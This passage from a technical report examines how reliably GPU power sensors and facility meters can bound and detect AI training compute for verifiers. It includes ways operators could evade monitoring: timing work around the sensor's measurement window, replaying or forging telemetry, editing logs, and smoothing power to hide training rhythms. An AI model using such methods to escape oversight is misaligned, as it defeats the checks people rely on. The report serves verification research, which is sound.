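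The RTX 3090 and the A100 both report a new power value every 100 milliseconds. To find out how much of that time each value covers, the team ran a load that alternated between high and low power in a square wave, which also repeated every 100 milliseconds. A value averaged over the full 100 milliseconds always includes one complete cycle, so the readings should stay level, halfway between high and low. The RTX 3090's readings stayed level, but the A100's swung up and down and included intermediate values, so each A100 reading had to be an average over part of the cycle.

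The swings were slow because the load's cycle differed slightly from 100 milliseconds. The sensor's measuring window therefore drifted through the cycle, sometimes landing on the busy part and sometimes on the idle part.

To measure the window's length, the team calculated what the GPU would have reported with windows of different lengths and searched for the length that best matched the real readings. They repeated this 32 times for each of six load cycles and found a window of about 25 milliseconds for the A100. Calculating the expected readings from the square wave worked nearly as well as using the meter's data, so the team could also test GPUs in other people's data centers, where they couldn't attach a meter.

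| GPU and reading | New value every | Each value averages over | Share of time measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and other Volta or Pascal GPUs | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| RTX 3090, instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | unclear |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |
| GH200, processor part | 100 ms | 10 ms | 10% |

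The H100's default power reading is a one-second average, but it may not cover the whole second. The chip could compute the average from ten separate 25-millisecond measurements, and on a steady load the result would look much the same as if it had measured continuously. Yang and colleagues describe the reading as a one-second running average of the instantaneous one, which would mean that it has the same gaps. NVIDIA hasn't documented the calculation.

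### Why a single run can be 39% wrong

Yang and colleagues then measured the energy of nine real programs, including matrix multiplication, image decoding, an options-pricing calculation and the training benchmarks ResNet-50 and BERT. They first ran each program once and added up the power that nvidia-smi reported. Compared with the external meter, the results were wrong by 39.27% on average and by up to about 70%.

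On an RTX 3090 set to report one-second averages, the readings missed part of the energy a short program used because the averaging lagged. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the program and discarded the first 1.25 seconds of readings.

On the A100, repeating a program doesn't by itself make the power reading more accurate if the program's length is a multiple of 100 milliseconds, because the sensor measures the same part of the program each time. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds and draws 600 W for the first 25 and 200 W for the other 75, for a true average of 300 W. If the sensor's window coincides with the first 25 milliseconds, the sensor reads 600 W on every repetition. If the window falls entirely within the other 75, it reads 200 W every time. The user can't control where the window falls, because the sensor's cycle starts when the GPU boots. With a load that repeated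 every 100 milliseconds, the error varied between trials with a standard deviation of up to 30%.

The solution is to insert a 25-millisecond pause after every few repetitions. Each pause moves the program by a quarter of the sensor's cycle, so the window falls on the next quarter of the program. After four positions, the window has covered the whole program once:

(600 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 300 W

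A pause of 25 milliseconds works because it is exactly as long as the window, so the four positions neither overlap nor leave a gap. In a test with 64 repetitions of a 100-millisecond load, four pauses lengthen the run by only about 1.6%. With four or eight pauses, the standard deviation of the error fell below 5%.

The user runs a program 32 times or for at least five seconds, adding eight pauses if the GPU measures power only part of the time. The user then repeats the trial four times with random delays between trials, discards the start-up readings and shifts the rest in time to match the GPU's activity. This method reduced the average error on the nine programs to 4.89%.

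The remaining error was almost entirely steady. The results were 4.70% and 4.53% too low in the RTX 3090's two reporting modes and 5.43% too low on the A100. Correcting each card for its own slope and offset brought the error close to zero. These trials didn't include an H100, so the percentages apply to it only by analogy.

Other researchers sometimes read more into the 39% than the experiment supports. For instance, *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) attributes the average change of 35% to part-time sampling and gives it as a reason for not using NVIDIA's energy counter naively. But two of the three cases behind that average were on the RTX 3090, which measures continuously. The Oxford team also tested the power reading, not the energy counter, and whether the counter has the same gaps is still an open question.

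### An H100 server in Aachen

In May 2025 a group led from RWTH Aachen University tested the power readings from nvidia-smi on a server with four H100s (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*). The group wanted to check the reliability of the GPU readings used to record energy in a public dataset, which other researchers use to find neural networks that need little energy to train.

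Researchers connected a calibrated laboratory power meter to the server's four power supplies and recorded a value every 100 milliseconds. They then trained 500 randomly chosen image-recognition networks, one at a time on one GPU, and recorded power readings from nvidia-smi at the same rate. The training totaled 53,850 epochs, or passes through the training data.

The energy figures for single epochs had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter's. For complete training runs, the correlation was 0.99.

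The discrepancy was mostly due to missing data. An average epoch lasted 11.8 seconds and should have produced about 118 readings, but nvidia-smi returned ten or fewer in 39% of epochs. None of those epochs showed high power. When the group left them out, the correlation for single epochs rose to 0.95. When they repeated the experiment on 20 networks and read the power directly from NVML, the library beneath nvidia-smi, the correlation was 0.99. They didn't find out why nvidia-smi returned so few readings.

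A verifier could easily catch missing readings by counting the entries in a log. A GPU polled every 30 seconds should have 86,400 entries for a 30-day month, so a log with far fewer has gaps.

The correlation of 0.99 for whole runs doesn't rule out a constant error, and nvidia-smi consistently reported less energy than the meter. The median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours on a typical run of 67 watt-hours, or about 12%. When all four GPUs worked together, the median was 12.2 watt-hours on 132 watt-hours, or about 9%.

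Those percentages are less certain than they look. The meter measured the whole server, so the group had to calculate the GPU's power:

GPU power = server power − processor power − memory power − everything else

Intel's built-in sensors gave the processor and memory figures. Everything else, such as fans and power supply losses, came to 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W in a stress test of the processors and memory. The group used 811 W for this remainder, a value they had measured during a calculation of large prime numbers and considered a good lower bound for a busy server. The GPU under test drew only 146–305 W. If the true remainder was 25 W higher, the formula would give 225 W for a GPU drawing 200 W, and an accurate GPU sensor would appear to read about 11% low.

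The GPU was also at most about 40% busy, so the experiment doesn't cover the power levels of large training runs. Its strongest evidence is that software readings of an H100 through NVML followed the meter closely from one 12-second epoch to the next, even though the chip's sensor may be measuring only a quarter of the time.

The group also tested Code Carbon, a popular tool that estimates a whole server's energy from its built-in sensors. Its estimates were within 10.3% of the meter's readings, partly by luck. The tool assumes that memory uses 3 W for every 8 gigabytes, which came to 750 W for this server, but the memory used about 12 W. That overestimate offset most of the roughly 800 W that no sensor measures. On a server with much less memory, the tool's estimate could be far too low.

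Reading the sensors can change the power they measure. *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a poster from another Aachen institute, describes tests on a Dell server with an A100 and three older GPUs, using a laboratory analyzer accurate to 0.07%. The poster reports that an idle server's power changed visibly when software began reading the GPU and processor sensors. In one test under load, the GPU lowered its clock speed when the readings started, which reduced the server's power. This would matter most for a verifier who turns on intensive logging only during an inspection, since the site might then draw different power from usual.

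### A 20-kilohertz meter on two workstation cards

Van der Vlugt and colleagues built PowerSensor3 because most meters are too slow to show how power draw changes within one GPU calculation. It takes 20,000 readings a second, its design is public, and the parts cost less than €100. A card can draw power from its cable and up to 75 W through its slot, so the team modified an adapter between the slot and the card, and measured both supplies. In a 50-hour test with a constant load, the average reading changed by no more than about 0.09 W.

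In April 2025, van der Vlugt and colleagues published comparisons of built-in power readings with an external meter for two workstation cards. On NVIDIA's RTX 4000 Ada, a two-second burst of arithmetic produced a spike to about 95 W, a rise to about 120 W as the clock sped up, and a series of short dips between batches of work. The card then took more than a second to return to idle. NVML's instantaneous reading matched the meter reasonably well but missed the dips. The researchers judged the average reading useless for measuring the energy of such a short calculation. On AMD's W7700, the built-in readings matched the meter closely throughout.

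The paper shows the agreement in graphs and doesn't give it as a percentage, so it can't be used to check the Oxford figure of ±5%. Neither card is a type that companies use to train large models. The team tested 5,120 versions of a signal-processing program to find the one that used the least energy. This took 38 minutes with the external meter. They estimate that it would have taken about two hours with the built-in sensor, because each version would have had to run repeatedly for a second or more.

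### AMD GPUs in two supercomputers

The Frontier and Portage tests, published in April 2026, covered far more hardware than the others. McDaniel and colleagues ran square-wave loads on up to 512 of Frontier's MI250X GPUs and 480 of the MI300A chips in Portage, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) system. They started the GPUs together so that they were all busy or idle at the same time.

The reference was a set of built-in sensors rather than a laboratory instrument. HPE puts them in each server, on the supply side of the last voltage conversion. In its own tests during development, HPE had found them accurate to within 5% on Frontier's servers and 1% on Portage's.

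The team gradually shortened the period of the square wave and checked whether each sensor still recorded the changes between busy and idle. The server sensors update every 100 milliseconds and often missed changes that came faster than that, however often software read them. Power calculated from AMD's energy counters tracked the changes until they were only a few milliseconds apart. A sensor that misses a change can still account for the energy if a counter keeps adding between readings.

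The researchers expected voltage conversion between Frontier's energy counters and its server sensors to cause a gap of 5–10%, and they measured 9% across their benchmarks. But the server sensors could be off by 5%, so the conversion loss could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, and the comparison can't separate that loss from an error in the counters. The paper's appendix also gives the usual gap on Frontier as within 5%, which doesn't fit the 9% measurement.

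Each Portage server has four chips, two of which share a power supply line with network cards. Measurements on 50 servers showed that the cards added about 30 W to each of those two chips' readings, and the team subtracted this amount. Without this correction, the extra 60 W per server would have overstated the power of four chips running at their 550 W limit by nearly 3%. An upper limit on compute would still hold despite this error, but a verifier could mistake the extra power for extra work on two of the chips.

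### Newer NVIDIA chips and the energy counter

Researchers have published many measurements of H200 and Blackwell GPUs since then, but mostly without testing the sensors they relied on. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compares the B200 and B300, which have power limits of 1,000 W and 1,100 W, using NVML readings taken 20 times a second. The researchers logged one GPU in each eight-GPU server and assumed, without checking, that the other seven drew about the same power. If those seven averaged 3% more than the logged one, the estimate for all eight would be about 2.6% low, even with a perfect sensor.

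The energy counter avoids some of these problems and is now the usual choice for short measurements. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, used it on H100s and H200s because one-second averages are too coarse to measure the energy of a short language model request. In one part of the study, they ran each GPU operation by itself for three half-second periods and accepted the result only if the power varied by no more than 5% between periods. That check would detect an erratic counter but not one that always read 5% low.

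The same limitation applies to *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents on two Blackwell server cards. It combines the GPUs' energy counters with power readings from the server's management controller, and assigns any power the individual sensors don't account for to a remainder that covers fans, conversion losses and other parts. If the GPU counters read low, the remainder would be larger. The researchers checked whether two sources for CPU power agreed, but this doesn't test the GPU figure.

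Enskat and Wiesner (2026) report in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* that built-in readings agreed with external measurements at the wall for two of the devices in their study. They ran nearly 3,000 training tests on six GPU models, including the A100 and AMD's MI210 but no H100, H200 or Blackwell chips. Average power varied by about 1% between repeats of the same test.

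A few groups have the equipment or the plans for better tests. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* describes tests in which the company metered both power inputs of a B300 server at the wall while recording the GPUs' own power readings. The company wanted to measure performance per watt, but the same data could show whether the GPU readings rise and fall with the server's power draw. In July 2026 slides, DORSAL (2026), a research group at Polytechnique Montréal, described the energy reporting on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 as "not particularly well studied" and proposed testing NVML on loads that change quickly.

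The most useful test for a verifier would be to run a 100-millisecond square-wave load on an H100 or B200 for an hour and compare the total from the GPU's energy counter with the total from an external meter. The test would then be repeated with the load shifted by 25 milliseconds. The ratio of the two totals would stay the same for every shift if the counter adds up power continuously, but would change if it measures power only a quarter of the time.

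### What the missed intervals do to a month's total

Until someone publishes such a test, a verifier can assume the worse case, in which an H100's energy total is based on measurements from only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and calculate how wrong that total could be.

Take a GPU that runs at full power 70% of the time and at 70% of full power for the rest, as it might when a training job waits for data. Its average is:

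0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of full power

A single reading at a random moment is either 1 or 0.7, and its standard deviation is 0.3 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.137, or about 15% of the average. Averaging many independent readings divides that by the square root of their number:

| Readings | Number | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 ms for a day | 864,000 | 0.016% |
| Every 30 seconds for a day | 2,880 | 0.28% |
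| Every 30 seconds for 30 days | 86,400 | 0.05% |

Even a log that keeps one reading every 30 seconds gives a monthly average within about 0.1%, if the readings fall at random points in the load's cycle.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) contains a similar result for a different quantity, an estimate of how fully a GB200 was using its arithmetic units. The estimate depends partly on momentary readings of clock speed. The researchers ran the GB200 for 50 minutes and kept only one reading every 30 seconds, about 100 in all. The resulting estimate, about 55%, was within 0.22 percentage points of the one from readings every second. One of their loads switched between two sizes of calculation every 10 seconds. Readings 30 seconds apart would alternate between the two sizes, so that test couldn't show what happens when sampling always hits the same part of a cycle.

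The error could be large if the sensor's 25-millisecond window always falls in the same part of a repeating load. Suppose the load repeats every 100 milliseconds, with 70 milliseconds at full power and 30 at 0.7 of full power, for an average of 0.91. The GPU would report 1 if the window always fell in the full-power part, which is 10% too high, and 0.7 if it always fell in the other part, which is 23% too low.

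For this to last a month by accident, the load and the sensor would have to stay almost perfectly in step. The full-power part leaves the window only 45 milliseconds of room to drift, which over 30 days is less than 2 parts in 100 million. Ordinary computer clocks differ by tens of parts in a million. At 20 parts in a million, the window would drift through the whole cycle every 83 minutes, about 500 times in the month, and the readings would average out to the right value. Yang and colleagues saw such a drift within seconds on their A100.

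Longer cycles cause smaller errors even when they stay in step with the sensor. The power of a large training run typically rises and falls about once a second, so each cycle contains ten of the sensor's windows. Because of the gaps between windows, the measured length of the full-power phase could be off by at most 75 milliseconds, or 7.5% of the cycle, which changes the average by about 2.5%. For a load that switches once a minute, the same timing error changes the average by about 0.04%.

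An operator could make a GPU under-report its power by watching the readings and timing the work to avoid the periods when the sensor measures. If the sensor measures for 25 of every 100 milliseconds, a GPU could in principle draw 700 W for the other 75 and drop to 100 W during the measurement. It would report 100 W, although its true average would be 550 W. This needs no access to the firmware, but the operator would lose a quarter of the GPU's working time, and real chips may not change power that fast. The meter on the server's rack PDU would still record the power actually drawn.

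### Independent errors and shared errors

Like the error of a revenue meter's transformers, the steady error of about 5% doesn't shrink with time. It does shrink across many GPUs if each one's error is independent. If errors are spread evenly between −5% and +5%, their standard deviation is 2.9%, and for the total of 10,000 GPUs it is:

2.9% / √10,000 = 0.029%

At the example site, where the GPUs draw 6 MW, that is about 1.7 kW, or what three GPUs draw. A 5% error shared by all the GPUs would be 300 kW, or what 500 GPUs draw, and adding more GPUs wouldn't reduce the percentage.

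The evidence doesn't settle how much of the error is shared between GPUs. The Oxford team found no pattern by model or manufacturer, which suggests that the errors are mostly independent. But the two cards in their energy tests both read about 5% low, nvidia-smi consistently read low on the Aachen server, and AMD's energy counters read 9% below the server sensors on Frontier. Each of these results has another possible explanation, and two cards are too few to show a trend. A data center's GPUs are also more alike than a mixed collection of cards. If a company buys 10,000 H100s, their resistors may come from a few production batches and have errors in the same direction, and the GPUs probably all run the same firmware.

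The direction matters to a verifier, since low readings make an upper limit on compute too low. If every GPU at the example site read 5.43% low, like the Oxford A100, and the logs showed 4,320 MWh for the month, the true figure would be:

4,320 / (1 − 0.0543) ≈ 4,568 MWh

The missing 248 MWh would run about 570 more GPUs at 600 W for the month. Adding 5% to the logged figure would account for 216 MWh of it.

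If errors are spread as above, metering 32 GPUs chosen at random would give the fleet's average error to within about 1%, with 95% confidence. The verifier would have to choose the GPUs, because an operator could pick ones that read correctly. The verifier would also have to repeat the test after any driver or firmware change. For modules on a shared board, the tester would have to meter whole servers with the GPUs at several power levels and compare the increase in power at the cord with the increase the GPUs report. Fans, processors and power supplies also draw more power as the GPUs work harder, so the tester would have to hold fan speed and processor load steady or measure fan and processor power separately.

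## What faster sampling reveals about a workload

Reading a meter more often shows how power rose and fell during the month, which can indicate what kind of work used the energy. It doesn't change the month's energy total.

This could matter to a verifier because the proposed reporting rules apply to training, while an energy total covers everything the GPUs did. Suppose the example site trained a model for 10 days and spent the other 20 on inference, running finished models to answer users' requests. With only the monthly total, a verifier would have to use all 4,320 MWh that the GPUs consumed to calculate an upper bound on training compute. If the verifier could tell which days were training days, it would count only 1,440 MWh, and the upper bound would be a third as high.

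Misclassifying hours affects the limit in the same way as coverage errors at a meter. If an hour of training is counted as inference, the upper limit on training can fall below the true amount, while the opposite mistake only makes the limit looser.

### The power rhythm of a training run

A large training run proceeds in iterations. In each one, thousands of GPUs calculate how the model should change, each using its own share of the data. They then exchange and combine their results so that every GPU continues from the same model, and the next iteration can't begin until they all finish. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes and that its draw can drop close to the idle level during the exchange.

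A meter far from the chips can detect these power changes because the GPUs make them at the same time. If 10,000 GPUs each lower their draw by 200 W at the same moment, the total falls by 2 MW. If they each vary by 200 W at unrelated times, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically varies by only about 20 kW (200 W × √10,000).

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the rhythm so that grid engineers can simulate it. In the model, a training run goes through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power is about 30% lower on average during the rest. Ko and Zhu chose the range of speeds because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle a second. They took the other figures from studies of GPUs in use. If computing fills two-thirds of the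 cycle at the example site, a 30% dip makes the GPUs' draw swing between 6.7 and 4.7 MW, with an average of 6 MW.

Real runs can look quite different. *EasyRider* describes a typical dip as an 80% drop in an H100's power, and the largest dips in the rack trace used for its tests were about 22 seconds apart. According to Choukse and colleagues, dips can be anywhere from a second or less to tens of seconds apart, depending on the scale of the job. In their recording of a large H100 run, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Software that overlaps communication with computing makes the dips shallower, and saving a copy of the model adds occasional long ones.

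Power also goes up and down during inference, sometimes by more than in training, but without a regular rhythm. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the servers keep adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones.

Slow records contain only hints of the difference between training and inference. Mughees and colleagues note that at hourly resolution, training resembles a large, fairly steady industrial load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites measurements from cloud data centers in which the synchronized peaks of training came within about 3% of maximum rated power, while inference peaks came within about 21%. A high, flat draw is therefore weak evidence of training, since a busy inference service could also produce one.

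### How averaging erases the rhythm

Most meters report an average over some stretch of time, and averaging shrinks any rhythm faster than that stretch. For a smooth rise and fall, the share of the swing that survives is:

share kept = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Here f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the length of the averaging window in seconds.

| Averaging window | Share kept of a 1 Hz rhythm | Share kept of a 22-second rhythm |
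|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 s | 64% | 99.9% |
| 1 s | 0% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | under 0.04% | under 0.8% |

Averaging over one-second windows removes a 1 Hz rhythm because each window contains one whole cycle and so has the same average. In a utility's 15-minute records, the example site's 2 MW swing would shrink to less than 1 kW on a reading of 12 MW.

Much of the equipment that operators already have averages power over one second, which smooths out a one-second cycle in the workload. The default power reading on an H100 is a one-second average, and so are the readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks. Ardestani and colleagues considered using their power monitoring to detect dips in training power as they happened, but found it too slow. The H100's instantaneous reading would be more useful. It misses three-quarters of each second, but it gives ten values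 a second, which is enough to follow a one-second cycle.

How often a meter takes a reading is separate from how long it averages each one. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle of a power fluctuation to avoid aliasing. For example, if power fluctuates at 0.9 Hz and the meter takes one momentary reading per second, it records a false fluctuation that repeats every 10 seconds.

### Finding the rhythm at a site's meter

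In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could detect training from a single meter on a whole facility. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own model for inference. In every simulated record, one large job took 90% of the peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt an existing model) shared the rest. The detector had to decide from five minutes of readings whether the large job was training or inference.

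The main difficulty is that the rhythm doesn't keep a constant speed. Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a rhythm at one fixed speed detected 98% of training runs when the speed was constant, but only 59% when it typically varied by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it varied by 0.4 Hz.

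Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, which follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the record into 16-second pieces that overlap by half.
2. For each piece, calculate how strongly the power repeats at each speed from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
3. Find the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest repetition, with a penalty for each jump in speed from one piece to the next.
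4. Report training if the path's average score is above a threshold, set so that only 1% of simulated inference records exceed it.

In simulations with 200 records of each kind at each setting, this method detected every undisguised training run when the speed varied by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the hardest case.

The researchers then tested slower sampling and longer averaging windows. Detection stayed close to 100% down to two readings a second, but fell to 33% at one reading a second. At 20 readings a second, detection was 94% with a half-second averaging window and 32% with a one-second window. The averaging formula explains most of this. At 0.9 Hz, a one-second window keeps 11% of the swing. Signal strength is proportional to the square of the swing, so only about 1% of the strength remains, consistent with the roughly hundredfold drop the researchers measured.

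Two readings a second is enough only if the meter doesn't filter its input first. Without a filter, rhythms faster than 1 Hz still show up, but at the wrong frequency. Many instruments filter out changes too fast for them to sample correctly, which would remove those rhythms, so such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

These requirements are modest. A meter that reports twice a second produces about 5 million readings a month, and electricians can clamp one around a supply cable without touching the computers.

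### Telling training from inference on a single GPU

Recordings made closer to the chip contain much finer detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cable that powers one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. 680 were of 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and the other 250 were of 25 non-AI tasks, including an idle GPU. A classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

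The classifier can't have relied on the rhythm of data exchange, because a lone GPU has nothing to exchange data with. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the clearest sign of training comes at the end of each step, when the GPU updates the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the power drops briefly.

The probe responds only to changes in current, from about 34 Hz upward. It can't detect steady current or measure energy, so a verifier would need an ordinary meter alongside it to bound compute. It also needs a cable dedicated to a single GPU, which the modules in most large AI servers don't have.

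In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari used no external instruments. They read nine values once a second from NVIDIA's monitoring library: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the GPU was, memory in use, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the server. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to eight GPUs at a time. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

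One reading a second can't capture a one-second rhythm, so this result must come from slower signs, such as how much memory a job occupies and how its power and memory use change together. The classifier also worked well on chips it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it was at least 99.8% accurate on undisguised work for every data center chip they held out, and 100% accurate for most of them.

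| Study | What the researchers measured | Readings per second | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026 | power of a whole facility | 20, and as few as 2 | simulated | at least 96% of undisguised runs, with 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | current into one GPU | 10 million | 930 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | nine readings from the GPU itself | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |

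The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because each study set a different task. Accuracy also depends on the mix of work. About 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, and the classifier labeled 3.06% of the other runs as training. If the example site's 10,000 GPUs all ran inference, the classifier would flag about 300 of them at any moment at that rate. A verifier could probably discount 300 flags scattered across the site, since a large training run would occupy thousands of GPUs for days.

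The power readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study also pass through software that the operator runs, and the researchers say their result holds only if hardware protections keep the operator from altering the readings. An external probe or facility meter avoids this problem if the verifier installs it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examines only whether the current into an H200 fits the work that the operator declared. This narrower test may suit a verifier better than a general classifier, because the verifier usually starts with a declaration to test.

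### From a detection to a tighter limit

Suppose a verifier at the example site runs Kimpson and colleagues' detector on every five-minute stretch of the month and gets the hardest-case rates of 96% detection and 1% false alarms. The detector would miss about 115 of the 2,880 stretches in the 10 training days, or 9.6 hours. It would also wrongly flag about 58 of the 5,760 stretches in the 20 inference days, or 4.8 hours.

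If the verifier counted only the flagged stretches, it would leave out about 58 MWh of the GPUs' 1,440 MWh of training energy, and the limit would be 4% too low before any other error. Because training runs last for days, the verifier can instead count everything between the first and last detection in a cluster as training, which recovers nearly all the missed hours. Isolated false alarms would come about eight hours apart and would rarely form a cluster. Counting them anyway would add about 29 MWh, or 2%.

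This works for a site that does one thing at a time. If half the GPUs train a model while the other half serve users, the rhythm is present all month, but a record of the whole site can't show how much energy each half used. The verifier would have to count all the energy or put fast meters on individual racks.

Detecting the rhythm also doesn't show how large the run was. The same swing in power could come from a large run with shallow dips or a smaller one with deep dips, so estimating the compute still requires the energy and the efficiency ceiling. At a site that may legally train small models or fine-tune existing ones, a detection is only a reason to investigate the size of the run.

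### What could make detection unreliable

The evidence for facility-level detection comes from simulated power data. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements but couldn't check it against recordings from the largest sites, which companies keep private. Kimpson and colleagues' inference model is less well supported, because they built it from descriptions of how inference software schedules work and never compared it with real power data. The 1% false-alarm rate holds only if a real site's inference looks like the simulated kind. A verifier could avoid relying on simulated inference by setting the detection threshold from recordings of the site itself, made when it is known not to be training.

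The detector also searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A run whose main dips come 22 seconds apart, as they do in the *EasyRider* trace, has its strongest rhythm at about 0.05 Hz, well below that range. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer stretches of the record.

Results may not carry over between single GPUs and large sites. Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 during training and found that the rhythm of training changed its 370 W draw by only a few watts, about 0.4%, because a single card never stops to exchange data with others. Gargiulo and Kulp made all their recordings on one H200 and leave testing other devices to future work.

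Loads other than training can also repeat regularly. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including a scientific calculation with a similar loop, a power controller that oscillates, and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Even a more elaborate classifier scored each of them as training at least 97% of the time. On real hardware, the A100's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. Such controllers run independently, so their rhythms should mostly cancel across thousands of GPUs, but the rhythm of inference on large batches of stored documents might not. Mistaking these loads for training is safe when setting an upper bound on compute, because it adds energy to the training total. It could also lead to a false accusation, so a verifier should ask what else was running before concluding anything.

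In all three studies, detection rates fell when the researchers disguised the training.

Very fast sampling can also reveal more than a verifier needs to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, as well as users' text. An operator could reasonably refuse a 10 MHz probe for that reason and accept a meter that reports twice a second. A slower probe could be a compromise, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

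### Batteries and smoothing that flatten the signal

Grid operators want to remove the same rhythm in power use that a verifier wants to record. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and power swings at those frequencies can make them oscillate. Choukse and colleagues list some below 1 Hz and others between 1 and 2.5 Hz, which overlap with the rhythm of training. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the grid with a disturbance of about 200 MW, and large training runs could produce bigger swings. Utilities may therefore limit how much a site's power varies at certain frequencies, for example between 0.1 and 20 Hz.

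Operators can comply in several ways. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes one, power shelves with capacitors that charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. When a rack trained a language model, the shelves lowered its peak draw from the grid by 30% and largely eliminated the variation. They store 65 joules per GPU. Leveling the draw of a GPU that uses 1,000 W for two-thirds of a second and 700 W for the other third takes about 67 joules, so capacitors of this size could hide almost all of a typical rhythm from any meter upstream of them. They could hide much less of a deep dip that lasts several seconds.

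Batteries can smooth slower changes. The *EasyRider* prototype spreads a sudden drop in rack power over 30 seconds or more. The system in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) combines batteries with supercapacitors, which respond faster, and in numerical tests it kept a data center's power mostly between 120 and 130 MW. It targets variation around 0.5 Hz, which is inside the range that Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches.

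Software can do the same job by giving GPUs pointless arithmetic during the dips. Meta's version draws up to 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues found that it completely removed the pulses on a training cluster that spanned a whole region. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach, which the company chose partly because it could quickly test it with real training jobs on its existing machines.

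Filling the dips with arithmetic also raises total energy use. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a GPU setting that keeps power from falling below 90% of the maximum raised energy use by 10.5%. At the example site, that would add about 450 MWh of GPU energy in a month of training, as much as 1,050 more GPUs would use. A verifier would have to count all of it as possible training compute. Filling the dips with batteries or capacitors adds only the small losses in those devices.

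If stored energy smooths the power draw, a verifier can still find the rhythm by metering between the storage and the GPUs. Metering the battery itself would also work, because a battery has to charge and discharge in time with the rhythm to level it out. If software fills the dips inside the GPU, the chip's own draw is nearly level, so moving the meter closer doesn't reveal the rhythm. The verifier would then have to count the whole month's energy toward the training limit or find another way to establish which hours were inference.

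## Who controls each meter, and checking one layer against another

A verifier who receives a month of power data needs to know who could have changed the numbers before they arrived. At most points on the power path, the people who could have done so work for the operator.

### From the chip to the grid connection

NVIDIA writes a GPU's firmware, but the operator owns the chip and runs the driver and logging software that pass on its power readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its own use. The H100's firmware is hard to rewrite because it is closed and signed by NVIDIA, but someone with enough control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp add that an operator could record the readings from a permitted job and play them back while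 a hidden job runs. A better classifier wouldn't detect this, because the replayed readings are genuine.

Altering a log is often easier than altering a sensor. *Automated service monitoring in the deployment of ARCHER2* (2023) describes how power data are collected on ARCHER2, a British supercomputer built by HPE. Controllers in each cabinet read the power of the rectifiers, and HPE's software copies the values every five seconds to a file on an administration computer. This works for a computing center that wants to avoid overloading its machine room, but an administrator could probably change a month of readings in such a file with a text editor.

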